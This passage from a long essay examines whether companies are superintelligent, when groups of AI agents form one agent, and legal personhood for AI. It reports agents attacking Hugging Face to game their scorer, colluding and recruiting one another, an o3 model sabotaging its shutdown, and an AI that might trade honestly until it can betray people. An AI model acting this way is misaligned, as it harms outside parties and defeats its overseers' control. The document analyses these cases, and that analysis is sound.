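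Scott Alexander made a similar reply in a 2015 essay, *Things That Are Not Superintelligences*, arguing that organising people gets more work done but doesn't produce a mind that can see what none of them can. In *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation?*, Robert Miles argues that a company that employs a good chemist, a good lawyer and a good accountant is good at more things than any one person, but may be no better at chemistry than its chemist. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between systems that think faster, systems that combine many minds and systems that think better. Companies come closest to the second kind, although Bostrom reserved the name "collective superintelligence" for something much more powerful than any existing group.

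In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who discussed each move and voted on it. He won, but only after 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. Discussion had raised the crowd's play far above the level of its average member. The crowd relied heavily on a few strong players, such as the young American champion Irina Krush, whose analysis many others followed.

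Companies are also limited by communication. *The UFAI among us* describes them as badly designed AI systems built from people, which pass information down a hierarchy well but up it poorly. The ferry captains' request for warning lights is an example. Hiring more people also can't speed up thinking that has to be done in sequence. If a plan has a hundred steps that each take an hour of thought and depend on the one before, a thousand employees still need a hundred hours, while a program that thinks ten times as fast as a person needs ten. A company that wants another engineer like its best one has to find or train her, while a developer can run a second copy of a program as soon as a computer is free.

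These replies assume that a company's abilities are those of its people, but *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* counts an organisation's information technology as part of the organisation. On that definition, the example of Go stopped holding in 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. None of its builders could have beaten him. A company can therefore exceed its most capable member by building a machine that does, but its power then depends on AI, and this doesn't show that companies were superhuman at such tasks before.

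The claim about conflicting goals also needs qualifying, because a company's human members limit the harm it does. Arbital grants that companies such as tobacco firms have treated outsiders with complete indifference. But an executive may pass up a profit because he fears prosecution, and the staff would balk at a plan that killed them along with everyone else. A machine with no human members might lack this limit. The limit mostly protects people from outcomes that would also hurt insiders, so it did little for smokers.

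If these differences are real, the comparison doesn't show that superintelligent machines would be no more dangerous than companies. But the differences don't show that companies are safe, and a harm that a company is doing now is just as serious even if a future machine might do worse.

### Companies need people who can refuse

Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* draws a reassuring lesson from the same comparison, which is that perhaps we can live with intelligent machines. We already live with companies, which pursue their missions without love for anybody and have done both great damage and great good.

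Our having survived companies is good evidence that we will survive AI only if whatever made companies bearable also applies to AI. Even companies sometimes took a long time to bring under control. The English East India Company became the ruling power in Bengal after a battle in 1757, and the British government didn't take over its Indian territories until 1858. Arbital points out that companies also face rivals, governments and customers made up of people who think as fast as their own staff. A machine that acted much faster than any regulator would not face the same pressure.

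The other safeguard is that a company or a state needs many people's cooperation to do anything large, and some of them may refuse, delay or talk to a journalist. In August 1991, Soviet leaders attempting a coup wanted a special forces unit to storm the Russian parliament building, but its officers refused. The coup collapsed within days.

AI agents could remove this obstacle. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay quotes a 2025 piece by Dean Ball, who later became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball wrote that a chief executive's order "loses some fidelity" at each level of management. He thought that up to millions of AI agents would readily obey an executive's order, and suggested that a president might gain similar control over the government.

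Farrell and Shalizi doubt that it would be so simple, because orders leave difficult choices open. In the 1930s, for example, the American agency that ran public works had to balance reviving the economy against helping the unemployed immediately. There is no formula for weighing one against the other, so officials at every level kept adjusting their aims to what they found. Junior officials might also learn to write documents that lead an AI system to report favorably on them. These are good reasons to expect AI agents to carry out orders imperfectly, but nobody would regain the power to refuse a clear order.

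*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends this argument from single organisations to a whole society. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people vote, choose what to buy and decide which ideas to pass on, and partly because these systems need people to function. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, and it can't entirely ignore people it needs as soldiers and officials. If machines do most of the work and taxes on their owners fund the state, that reason becomes weaker. Something similar has happened in some countries where oil revenue funds the government and it depends less on its citizens' consent.

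On this account, each firm replaces staff because its competitors do, and each government follows because it fears falling behind. No machine has to seize power or even want it. The changes can then reinforce each other. Companies that need few workers can use their profits to influence laws and the media, and the new laws may make it easier to replace more people. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* takes the economic part of this to its extreme by considering companies that automate their management as well as their workforce. Such companies might keep trading with one another even if the trade was no use to people.

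The conclusion depends on how much AI replaces and on whether people keep their formal powers. Citizens who still had the vote could tax the machines' owners and share out the money, and shareholders could still dismiss a board. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such powers would remain effective for long once nothing else depended on the people who held them. The oil states support this political prediction only in part, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

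Developers could also try to build refusal into the models, which they already train to turn down some requests. This could preserve part of the old safeguard. But a human workforce contains thousands of people with different consciences, so an order that most accept may still trouble someone with access to the files. Copies of a single model are likely to respond to the same order in much the same way, and the company that trains the model has a lot of influence over which orders it refuses.

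## Can many AI agents together form one agent?

AI agents can write to each other, divide up work and hold each other to promises. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, warn that this might lead several simple AI systems to accidentally form an agent with goals and abilities that none of them has alone. They propose a test for when a group has become one agent.

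### Predicting what a change will do

Like Dennett's intentional stance, the test treats a group as an agent if doing so predicts how it behaves. But a prediction can succeed by luck, as when the analyst mistook branch managers' unconnected habits for a firm's goal. The description must therefore also predict how the group would respond to changes. Replacing those managers would probably end the pattern, whereas a firm that really had this goal would pursue it through their successors.

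The test has four steps:

1. Write a detailed causal model of the group, which covers what each member can choose, what it wants, and how it would change its strategy if its circumstances changed.
2. Write a simpler model in which one decision-maker with one goal replaces several members.
3. Fix a translation between the models, so that each change to the detailed model corresponds to a change to the simple one.
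4. Make a change in both models and compare the results.

If the results agree for every change the translation covers, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one. The group counts as one agent if, in addition, the decision-maker in the simple model picks the best strategy for its goal in all circumstances.

A stone could meet this last requirement if it is treated as having no preference among outcomes, because anything it did would then be optimal. Jørgensen and colleagues exclude such trivial agents by requiring that an agent's strategy change in some circumstances. They also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if none of its members would ever change their own strategies. The proof assumes that the simple model keeps all the information its decision-maker acts on, and that every change to the simple model matches some change to the detailed one. On those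 assumptions, Gode and Sunder's trading programs, which bid at random and never adapted, would not together form a non-trivial agent, however efficient their market was.

The main example of a group that passes is actor-critic, a common design for learning programs. One part, the actor, picks an action, and the other, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor aims for the highest prediction, and the critic aims to make its predictions match the reward that follows, so neither part aims for reward.

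Suppose such a program steers a delivery robot, which earns 3 points by turning left and 5 by turning right. An accurate critic predicts 3 and 5, so the actor turns right. Then roadworks reduce the reward for turning right to 1. The critic corrects its prediction, and the actor turns left. A simple model that treats the whole program as one agent seeking reward predicts both choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this model is a valid abstraction of a one-step actor-critic program. Their proof explains why the whole program seems to have a reason to influence the world around it, even though a standard method for finding out what an agent has reason to influence implied that neither the actor nor the critic had one.

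The whole system seeks reward only while the critic keeps updating its predictions. If somebody froze those predictions at 3 and 5, the actor would keep turning right even after the roadworks began. The simple model has no critic, so it can't represent that change.

### Five countries vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each vote on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution, presumably because it comes with production, but each extra unit benefits them less, and the world's total pollution harms them. A citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where q is the home country's pollution, Q is the world's, and a, b and d differ from person to person.

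The simple model replaces each country's citizens with a single agent whose formula has the same form but its own values of A, B and D. Such a country does best by polluting q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q units, where Q is total pollution. If two countries each have A = 12 and B = D = 1, each pollutes 2 units, for a total of 4. If a tax then lowers the first country's A to 9, that country cuts its pollution to 1 unit. The second raises its own to 2.5, because an extra unit does less harm when the total is lower. Treating each country as one agent is enough to predict both changes, without information from individual citizens.

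The simulation used three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report how much each level of pollution is worth to them, and the country picks the level with the highest total. Each citizen pays for any loss their report causes the others, so citizens do best by reporting honestly. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle citizen's preferred level. Under random dictatorship, a lottery picks one citizen to decide for the country.

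The researchers changed how much citizens gained from pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network to translate these changes into changes in the countries' goals, and then compared the predicted pollution with the actual pollution. The table also gives the error from predicting that the changes would have no effect.

| Voting rule | Error if countries are agents | Error if nothing changes | Effect on error |
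|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The first rule does so well partly because adding up the citizens' formulas gives another formula of the same shape, so the country has the kind of goal the simple model assumes. Under random dictatorship, each citizen is consistent, but the country's goal depends on who wins the lottery.

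Jørgensen and colleagues call the example a proof of concept and say they put simplicity before realism. It contains no AI systems, and its citizens always make the best choice available to them. Each country settles only one question, so the discursive dilemma can't arise. The agent model was also compared with a weak alternative, and a neural network trained to predict pollution directly, without any agents, might have done equally well.

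The test also depends on what the translation may change. If it can give a group a new goal after every change, almost any group will pass. In the simulation, the translation could change only one of the two ratios that describe a country's goal. Jørgensen and colleagues think the right restriction varies from case to case, so whoever applies the test has to decide which changes should leave a goal the same. Ann and Ben's market, where the imaginary planner's weights changed with ownership, passes only if the translation may change the weights.

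### Conventions that nobody chose

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied groups of language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). In the main experiment, they repeatedly paired up 24 copies of one model at random, and each copy had to pick one of ten letters. If the letters matched, each copy in the pair gained 100 points, and otherwise each lost 50. They showed each copy its last five rounds and told it to maximise its own points, but didn't tell it that it belonged to a group.

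With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter by round 15. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agreed in about as many rounds. Like the buyers and sellers in Hayek's tin market, the copies produced an orderly result that none of them had aimed for.

The groups also developed preferences that their members didn't start with. When the only letters were Q and M, a fresh copy of Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with having no preference. Yet the groups tended to settle on M, because the copies treated the two letters differently once they had a record of past rounds. A copy that had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, played M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped in its record, it played Q only 45.1% of the time. On average, copies chose M 56.3% of the time in their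 third round, and each success with M made them more likely to choose it again. Testing only fresh copies would not have revealed this bias.

Once a group had agreed on a letter, the researchers added copies that always chose the other letter. Depending on the model and the letter, these copies had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group before the rest switched. In one experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

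Choosing the same letter falls far short of having a shared goal, because no copy was trying to get the group to agree and the group did nothing with the letter afterwards. Each group also consisted of copies of a single model choosing between meaningless labels.

### The agents that were meant to work alone

In July 2026, AI agents built a much more elaborate organisation without being asked. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant each to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research.

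Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They joined the attack mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

The board began with one agent's request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. About ten hours in, an agent with the same task as the founder but a much larger computing budget introduced itself. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its work. The successor sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with the successor. But other agents were the main coordinators of the attack. They gave out the work, and members specialised in what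 they called lanes.

The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. A resource could have an "owner", and agents could post HOLD, STOP or VETO to prevent others from acting. In one case, a shared file disappeared while agent B, the only one supposed to change it, wasn't responding. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up what another agent had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. When B returned, it thanked D and promised to leave the file alone. The rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and then went ahead.

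Some of the agents' conventions spread slowly. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox for replies, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the board had become too cluttered. The next day, other agents were copying the format. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had written them.

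Some agents also made commitments that could make them fail their own tasks. The successor appointed recruiters, who looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and urged them to try experiments that might end their runs. An agent called KAM1196A promised to run one, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent replied that its own task was already lost and that the result could save hundreds, and added "please honor commit". KAM1196A's reasoning included "We should obey collective", and it apparently decided to go ahead, though METR couldn't confirm that it did. Other agents put themselves first. One had proposed a series of experiments that helped only the group, but it cancelled its own when its turn came because of the risk to its task.

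METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and warned that they may have exaggerated how well coordinated the agents were. An agent's written reasoning also may not show what caused its behaviour.

### More than a crowd, less than a company

In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) distinguishes the message board from the Board, his name for the social order that the agents created by using it. He considers the Board more than a statistical aggregate because nobody set it up on purpose, its projects and conventions outlasted individual agents, its members had different roles within one body, and they treated its demands as reasons to act. The agents jointly produced an order that then constrained each of them, which he calls self-transcendence. He compares it to a queue, which exists only because people stand in it but still makes each of them wait.

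He also thinks the Board fell short of being a corporate agent, because it had no clear membership, no single procedure for making decisions, and no way to be held responsible. But the Board meets some of the usual conditions for a group agent surprisingly well.

The Board had something like representations of its surroundings, and the agents corrected them. After one agent tried a dangerous experiment and never returned, others warned everyone not to repeat it. The agents first blamed some unexplained restarts on a lack of memory, but dropped the idea when others reported counterexamples. They wrongly thought the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but agents can have false beliefs. A stronger objection to calling the Board an agent is that anyone could post anything, and no rule decided which of two conflicting reports the group accepted.

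The Board also had a fairly stable goal, which a market lacks. The agents tried several ways to get past the scorer, including the attack, and switched to another when one seemed blocked. But the Board's goal may have been only one that each member already had. An AI system classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the collective. METR hadn't checked these classifications in detail.

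The risky experiments are better evidence of a common goal, because some members took risks for the others. However, several of them believed they had already failed their own tasks and so had little to lose.

The agents could clearly act together. METR thinks they reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. They also knew what they were contributing to, as Pettit requires of members.

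A group agent also needs what Pettit calls a plan for making plans. The agents had ways to assign work and block each other's actions, but no agreed way to decide what the Board as a whole should aim for. If OpenAI had given half of them a different kind of task, nothing about the Board would have determined whether it took on the new purpose, split up or dissolved. Pettit's strangers on the beach also lacked such a plan, although they were far less organised.

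Pettit also gives special weight to whether a group can make and keep commitments to outsiders. Individual agents made promises to each other, but nobody could make one for the Board, so Hugging Face would have had nobody to negotiate with. Even the signatures only proved which agent had written a message.

Grinbaum's description is therefore roughly right. The agents went well beyond the aggregate agency of the letter game, and at times they acted jointly on a large scale, but they hadn't become a group agent. The press, less carefully, soon wrote of a "hive mind". Grinbaum compares this to an ancient Jewish story in which two hundred angels instantly become a single band by swearing an oath on Mount Hermon. The agents' organisation grew out of thousands of small exchanges, with no such oath. He worries that if people treat the Board as the culprit, they will pay less attention to those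 who built, ran and supervised the agents.

### One model, many copies

A simpler possible explanation is that the agents in the attack looked organised only because near-identical systems respond in near-identical ways to the same text. About 95% of them were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar tasks and read the same board.

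Much of the record fits this. Agents immediately understood messages that seem too short to make sense to anyone else, and METR suggests they shared context because they were the same or similar AIs. Two of them apparently invented mailboxes independently. The agents had learned words like "veto" and "owner" from human writing, and one researcher told METR that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. Many joined in with hardly any thought about whether doing so would help their own task.

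But if every agent had responded in the same way, they couldn't have divided up the work. Riedl (2025) studied this problem in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, using a game in which each agent proposes a whole number and the sum has to match a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's guesses and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If ten agents all proposed the same number, the total would be a multiple of ten, so they could never reach 63. To reach it, they have to propose different numbers while working towards the same total.

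*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes Riedl's experiments, in which groups of ten agents with plain instructions showed little coordination. Giving each agent a persona created lasting differences between them, and telling them to think about the other agents made the group's behaviour more stable. Riedl concludes that instructions can turn a collection of agents into an integrated group. Near-identical models therefore don't coordinate automatically, though these agents, unlike those on the board, couldn't send messages.

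Messages on the board could create the necessary differences between copies. A copy assigned to recruit others behaved differently from one asked to risk its own run. What the agents read also depended on what other agents had done. Among agents on the board, participation in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them confirmed a breakthrough. The similarity of the copies helps explain why so many reacted the same way, but the breakthrough came from particular agents that had built on each other's work.

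Similarity among members doesn't rule out a group agent either, since Pettit is willing to count a hive of very similar bees as one. The Board's weakness was that it had no procedure for settling its aims, and it would have had the same weakness even if its members had been copies of a hundred different models.

Jørgensen and colleagues propose a test that would require changing something and watching the result. The closest event to such a test came at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at once, including those that seemed to be coordinating the attack. Activity fell sharply, but the next day another agent was coordinating work, and others had returned to an earlier project. This suggests that the organisation could partly survive losing its leaders, but the evidence is weak because so many ordinary members stopped at the same time.

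A better experiment would give some agents a live board and others a recording of an earlier one, where no one would reply to them. If both groups behaved alike, the simpler explanation would look much stronger. METR couldn't have run this experiment with the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

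## Should an AI system have a company's legal status?

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI but not the agents, because an AI system, unlike a company, can't own property, make a contract or be a defendant. Some lawyers and philosophers have therefore asked whether AI systems should have a legal status like a company's.

In a 1992 article, the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum considered whether an AI system could serve as a trustee, managing property for someone else's benefit. A program might begin by advising a human trustee on investments, do so well that the trustee always follows its advice, and finally take over the role. One objection was that a program couldn't repay the beneficiaries if it lost their money, but Solum thought insurance could cover such losses. He also discussed whether AI systems could have constitutional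 rights. List notes that Solum saw an easy case for giving them freedom of speech if people would benefit from the information they produced, an argument that doesn't require the systems to matter for their own sake.

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in the 2010s that existing American law might already allow something similar. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose members can write most of its rules themselves:

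1. A person sets up an LLC with herself as the only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that makes the company do whatever a certain program decides.
3. She leaves, and the company now has property and a program but no members.

The model law on which several states base their rules dissolves an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this, but critics doubt that a court would agree. Even if a court did, the program would control a legal person, as a director does, without being one itself.

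In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Supporters said each robot could then have its own insurance. Critics such as the roboticist Noel Sharkey replied that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility for their machines, and in April 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea. The Commission never proposed it, and in October 2020 the Parliament called legal personality for AI systems unnecessary, because the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

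### A licence for machines

List answers critics like Sharkey by pointing out that a company's legal status doesn't excuse its directors, so an AI system's status needn't excuse its manufacturer. The legal scholar Waltermann likewise rejects the argument that AI systems shouldn't be legally responsible because others could hide behind them.

List would let an autonomous system work in a high-stakes setting, such as medicine or war, only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility for it. To be fit, the system must have moral judgment, information and control, as he also requires of a company. Assets or insurance would have to back the arrangement so that victims could get compensation.

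He gives the example of a self-driving car that must either hit a child or swerve and break a parked car's mirror. Nobody can list every such situation in advance, so the car needs some moral judgment. Engineers could write moral rules into its program, or train it on thousands of traffic situations labelled with the right response. Rules make it easier to check beforehand what the car will do, but moral principles are very hard to turn into code, and training may come closer to human judgment.

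In *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, Da Silva (2022) objects to both parts of List's condition. Requiring moral judgment could keep useful machines off the market. A medical program may make fewer mistakes than doctors without being able to reason about right and wrong, and regulators can test it and withdraw it if it proves dangerous. Making somebody else fully liable is unfair, because a responsibility gap arises only when nobody is fully to blame.

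Strict liability can also discourage the safer choice. Suppose that doctors misdiagnose 500 of every 10,000 patients, a program misdiagnoses 300, and each error does $100,000 of harm. A hospital that is strictly liable for the program pays $30 million. If it keeps its doctors and is liable only for their negligent errors, say a tenth of the total, it pays $5 million.

Da Silva suggests a no-fault insurance scheme, which would compensate patients without making anyone liable. That solves the problem of unfair blame, but someone has to fund the scheme, and developers have less reason to improve their programs if their contributions to it don't depend on how many patients the programs harm.

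A reviewer of List's paper suggested another arrangement. When an employee carelessly injures a customer at work, the employer usually has to pay. The court judges carelessness by what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what the employee was thinking. It could judge a machine's conduct the same way and make the owner pay when the machine falls below that standard. The hospital would then pay only for errors that a competent doctor would have avoided. The machine would not need moral judgment or legal personhood.

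List's licence could also require an applicant to accept liability in advance. Da Silva replies that the most plausible applicant is the company behind the system, and that making it pay is just ordinary corporate responsibility. That seems right for systems that a large company sells and supervises. Corporate responsibility helps less when the company has disappeared, or when nobody can tell whose system caused the harm.

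### Finding out which AI did it

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with an example of that last problem. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another developer's model and sends small, cheap models to examine nearby networks. Three months later, FBI agents tell him that his home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small models no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent recorded in the logs as having approved one of the connections.

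A court might want to know which human was behind the intrusion. Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identity to mean tying each act to a person, and "thick" identity to mean picking out a lasting AI actor with stable, coherent goals. They think the law needs both, because even a careful owner can't foresee or watch everything their agents do, and sometimes only a penalty that affects an agent's own plans will change its behaviour.

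They explain thick identity with the twins Anna and Betty. Whichever twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna may confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her own money before a court can take it. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

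Copies of an AI model could be like either pair. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend their self-interest to their copies, but small changes in wording often affect models' behavior for other reasons.

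Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It would have the legal powers of an ordinary company. The human owner would give an AI manager a secret digital key, and whatever the manager signed with it would count as the company's act. The manager could issue limited permissions to other AIs. One copy of the assistant might have permission to inspect network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. A bank could check each signature and permission against a public registry almost instantly.

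This would be a very simple attribution rule. The company couldn't argue that a subordinate had exceeded its authority, because the law would recognise only the company and the permission it had issued. Investigators could trace a signature to the company and its owners. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, but a court could make them pay more if they had underfunded the company or used it for fraud.

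The certificates work best where somebody checks them. A bank can refuse an unsigned payment, but an A-corp's agent could have got into the contractor's network without signing anything, because a badly protected router accepts a default password from anyone. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary use won't be enough, partly because some agents will lie and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. They want the law to require AI agents to register before acting in public, and businesses to check the agents' credentials.

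### Why an A-corp might have one set of goals

Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs, rather than officials, to work out which AIs share goals, because an AI needs computing power and usually money to pursue any goal, and the A-corp owns both.

Suppose an AI holds an A-corp's key and wants to book its user a flight to Istanbul, while a copy of it with different instructions wants to book one to Copenhagen. If the original gives the copy full control, the copy may spend the company's money on the wrong ticket, and the company will have no legal way to recover it. The original will therefore start by granting a small permission, such as finding a taxi to the airport, and grant more as it learns to trust the copy. Important powers should end up with AIs that share the keyholder's aims.

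Keyholders will make mistakes, but an A-corp whose managers pursue conflicting goals will waste its money, lose business and eventually be unable to pay for the computers its managers run on. The survivors should mostly be companies with coherent goals, which avoid breaking the law because paying damages would make those goals harder to achieve.

An A-corp resembles Hobbes's group with a single spokesman as long as one AI holds the key, and its decisions are as consistent as that AI's. If several people or machines share the key and vote, they could face the discursive dilemma even if they want the same thing, because they can disagree about the facts. The A-corp would then need a procedure for keeping its decisions consistent, which certificates don't supply.

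### Do badly run companies die?

The collapse of the British bank Barings is an example of selection. Nick Leeson, a trader in its Singapore office, also managed the staff who recorded and settled his trades, so he could hide his losses. The losses reached £827 million and ruined the bank in 1995. Selection eliminated a company that had given one employee too many permissions, but only after the money was lost and more than two centuries after the bank's founding in 1762.

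Studies of larger numbers of firms also suggest that selection favours good organisation but leaves a great deal of bad organisation in place. In a 2007 study of management at 732 manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen found that better-managed firms were more productive and more likely to survive. Plenty of badly managed firms were still in business, though, especially where competition was weak. Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity range got about twice as much output from the same inputs as one near the bottom.

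Firms also don't need one coherent set of goals to survive. The firms that Cyert and March described let their sales and finance departments pursue conflicting targets for years. A company has to pay its bills to stay in business, and it can often do that while its departments disagree.

Selection might work faster on A-corps than on human firms. A new A-corp could copy a successful company's whole management exactly, which no human firm can do, and a bad one might fail within days. However, selection would favor A-corps that make money, so it would favor obeying the law only if breaking the law costs more than it brings in.

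Limited liability makes that less likely. Suppose an A-corp with $50,000 can make $20,000 from a risky job that has a 10% chance of doing $5 million of damage. On average the job does $500,000 of harm. But the A-corp can lose only what it has, so it gains $20,000 nine times out of ten and loses $50,000 the other time, for an average profit of $13,000. Arbel and colleagues would let courts hold owners liable when a company has too little capital, and would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was necessary. Requiring a minimum level of capital or insurance would deal with the problem more directly.

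An AI may also have other ways to get resources. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on computers their developer was paying for, so they needed no property of their own. The threat of losing an A-corp's money matters only to an agent that can't get what it needs elsewhere.

Arbel and colleagues deny that they are treating machines as people, because their argument only requires AIs to behave as if they had goals, whether or not the AIs feel anything when they fail. Another objection is that an AI might behave well until it was rich enough to turn on people. They answer that a lawful way to get rich makes breaking the law less attractive, that courts could seize an A-corp's assets, and that other A-corps would want to protect the system they profit from. These are reasons for an AI to prefer trade, but an AI that planned to betray people later would also have a reason to trade honestly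 until then.

They also consider whether A-corps might gradually take over the economy. They answer that people could tax A-corps and vote to limit their size or keep them out of important industries. This answer relies on the formal powers that Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken.

### A person that can't be punished

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, argues that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, that none has to, and that for now none should. He says the law can grant legal personality because it is useful, as with companies, or to recognise that a being matters for its own sake. He thinks neither reason is good enough for AI yet, because no system has shown evidence of consciousness and existing law can deal with the practical problems.

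The law already lets programs make contracts for people. When a program makes a mistake, Chesterman says, the law treats the program as an extension of its user, so the mistake binds the user just as a slip of the pen binds the writer.

His main objection to the comparison with companies starts from the difference List also noted, that a company consists of people while an AI system is only built by them. He argues that a company's decisions ultimately trace back to people, whereas even an AI system's makers may not understand what it does. If it became a legal person, its makers could blame it and keep their own money. Suppose a self-driving taxi is a legal person that owes an injured pedestrian $2 million. If it is worth $40,000 and owns nothing but itself, she will get almost nothing. Compulsory insurance could pay her, but it could do that just as well if a company owned the taxi.

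A Canadian case shows that this fear has some basis. A chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a grieving passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a reduced fare after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

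Company decisions can be only partly traced back to people, as the Herald of Free Enterprise case showed, but in that case there were still people to question and prosecute.

Chesterman's objection applies fully to the European Parliament's idea but only partly to A-corps, which would have human owners and at least some capital. He accepts that lawmakers could create corporate structures for AI systems, as long as any limit on liability is open and the usual rules for companies apply. He and Arbel and colleagues still disagree, largely about thick identity. Arbel and colleagues want the law to influence the AI itself, while Chesterman would make developers keep their systems traceable, supervise them closely and set money aside for harm the systems might do.

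### What the statutes rule out

Some American states have declared by law that AI systems can't be persons, which is one of the options Chesterman lists. A 2022 Idaho statute bars granting personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, objects and parts of the environment. In 2023 North Dakota excluded artificial intelligence from its general legal definition of a person, which still includes organisations. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for artificial intelligence, plants, bodies of water or the weather.

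These laws would stop a court from treating the taxi as a person. They probably wouldn't stop an A-corp, because the legal person would be the company, not the software that runs it. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, goes further. It would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager, which would make A-corps impossible there.

Company law already contains some obstacles. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires a corporation's directors to be human. But Wyoming and Tennessee allow companies whose members govern them through software. Arbel and colleagues think A-corps would be a modest step from these laws, although they wouldn't copy the anonymity that software-governed companies often offer.

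Other laws make it harder to avoid liability by blaming an AI system. Since 1 January 2026, a California statute has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence to a lawsuit that the system caused the harm autonomously. The European Union's AI Act likewise places its duties on the people and companies that provide or use AI systems. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, but a revised directive makes manufacturers liable, even if they were not at fault, for defective software in products that go on sale after 8 December 2026.
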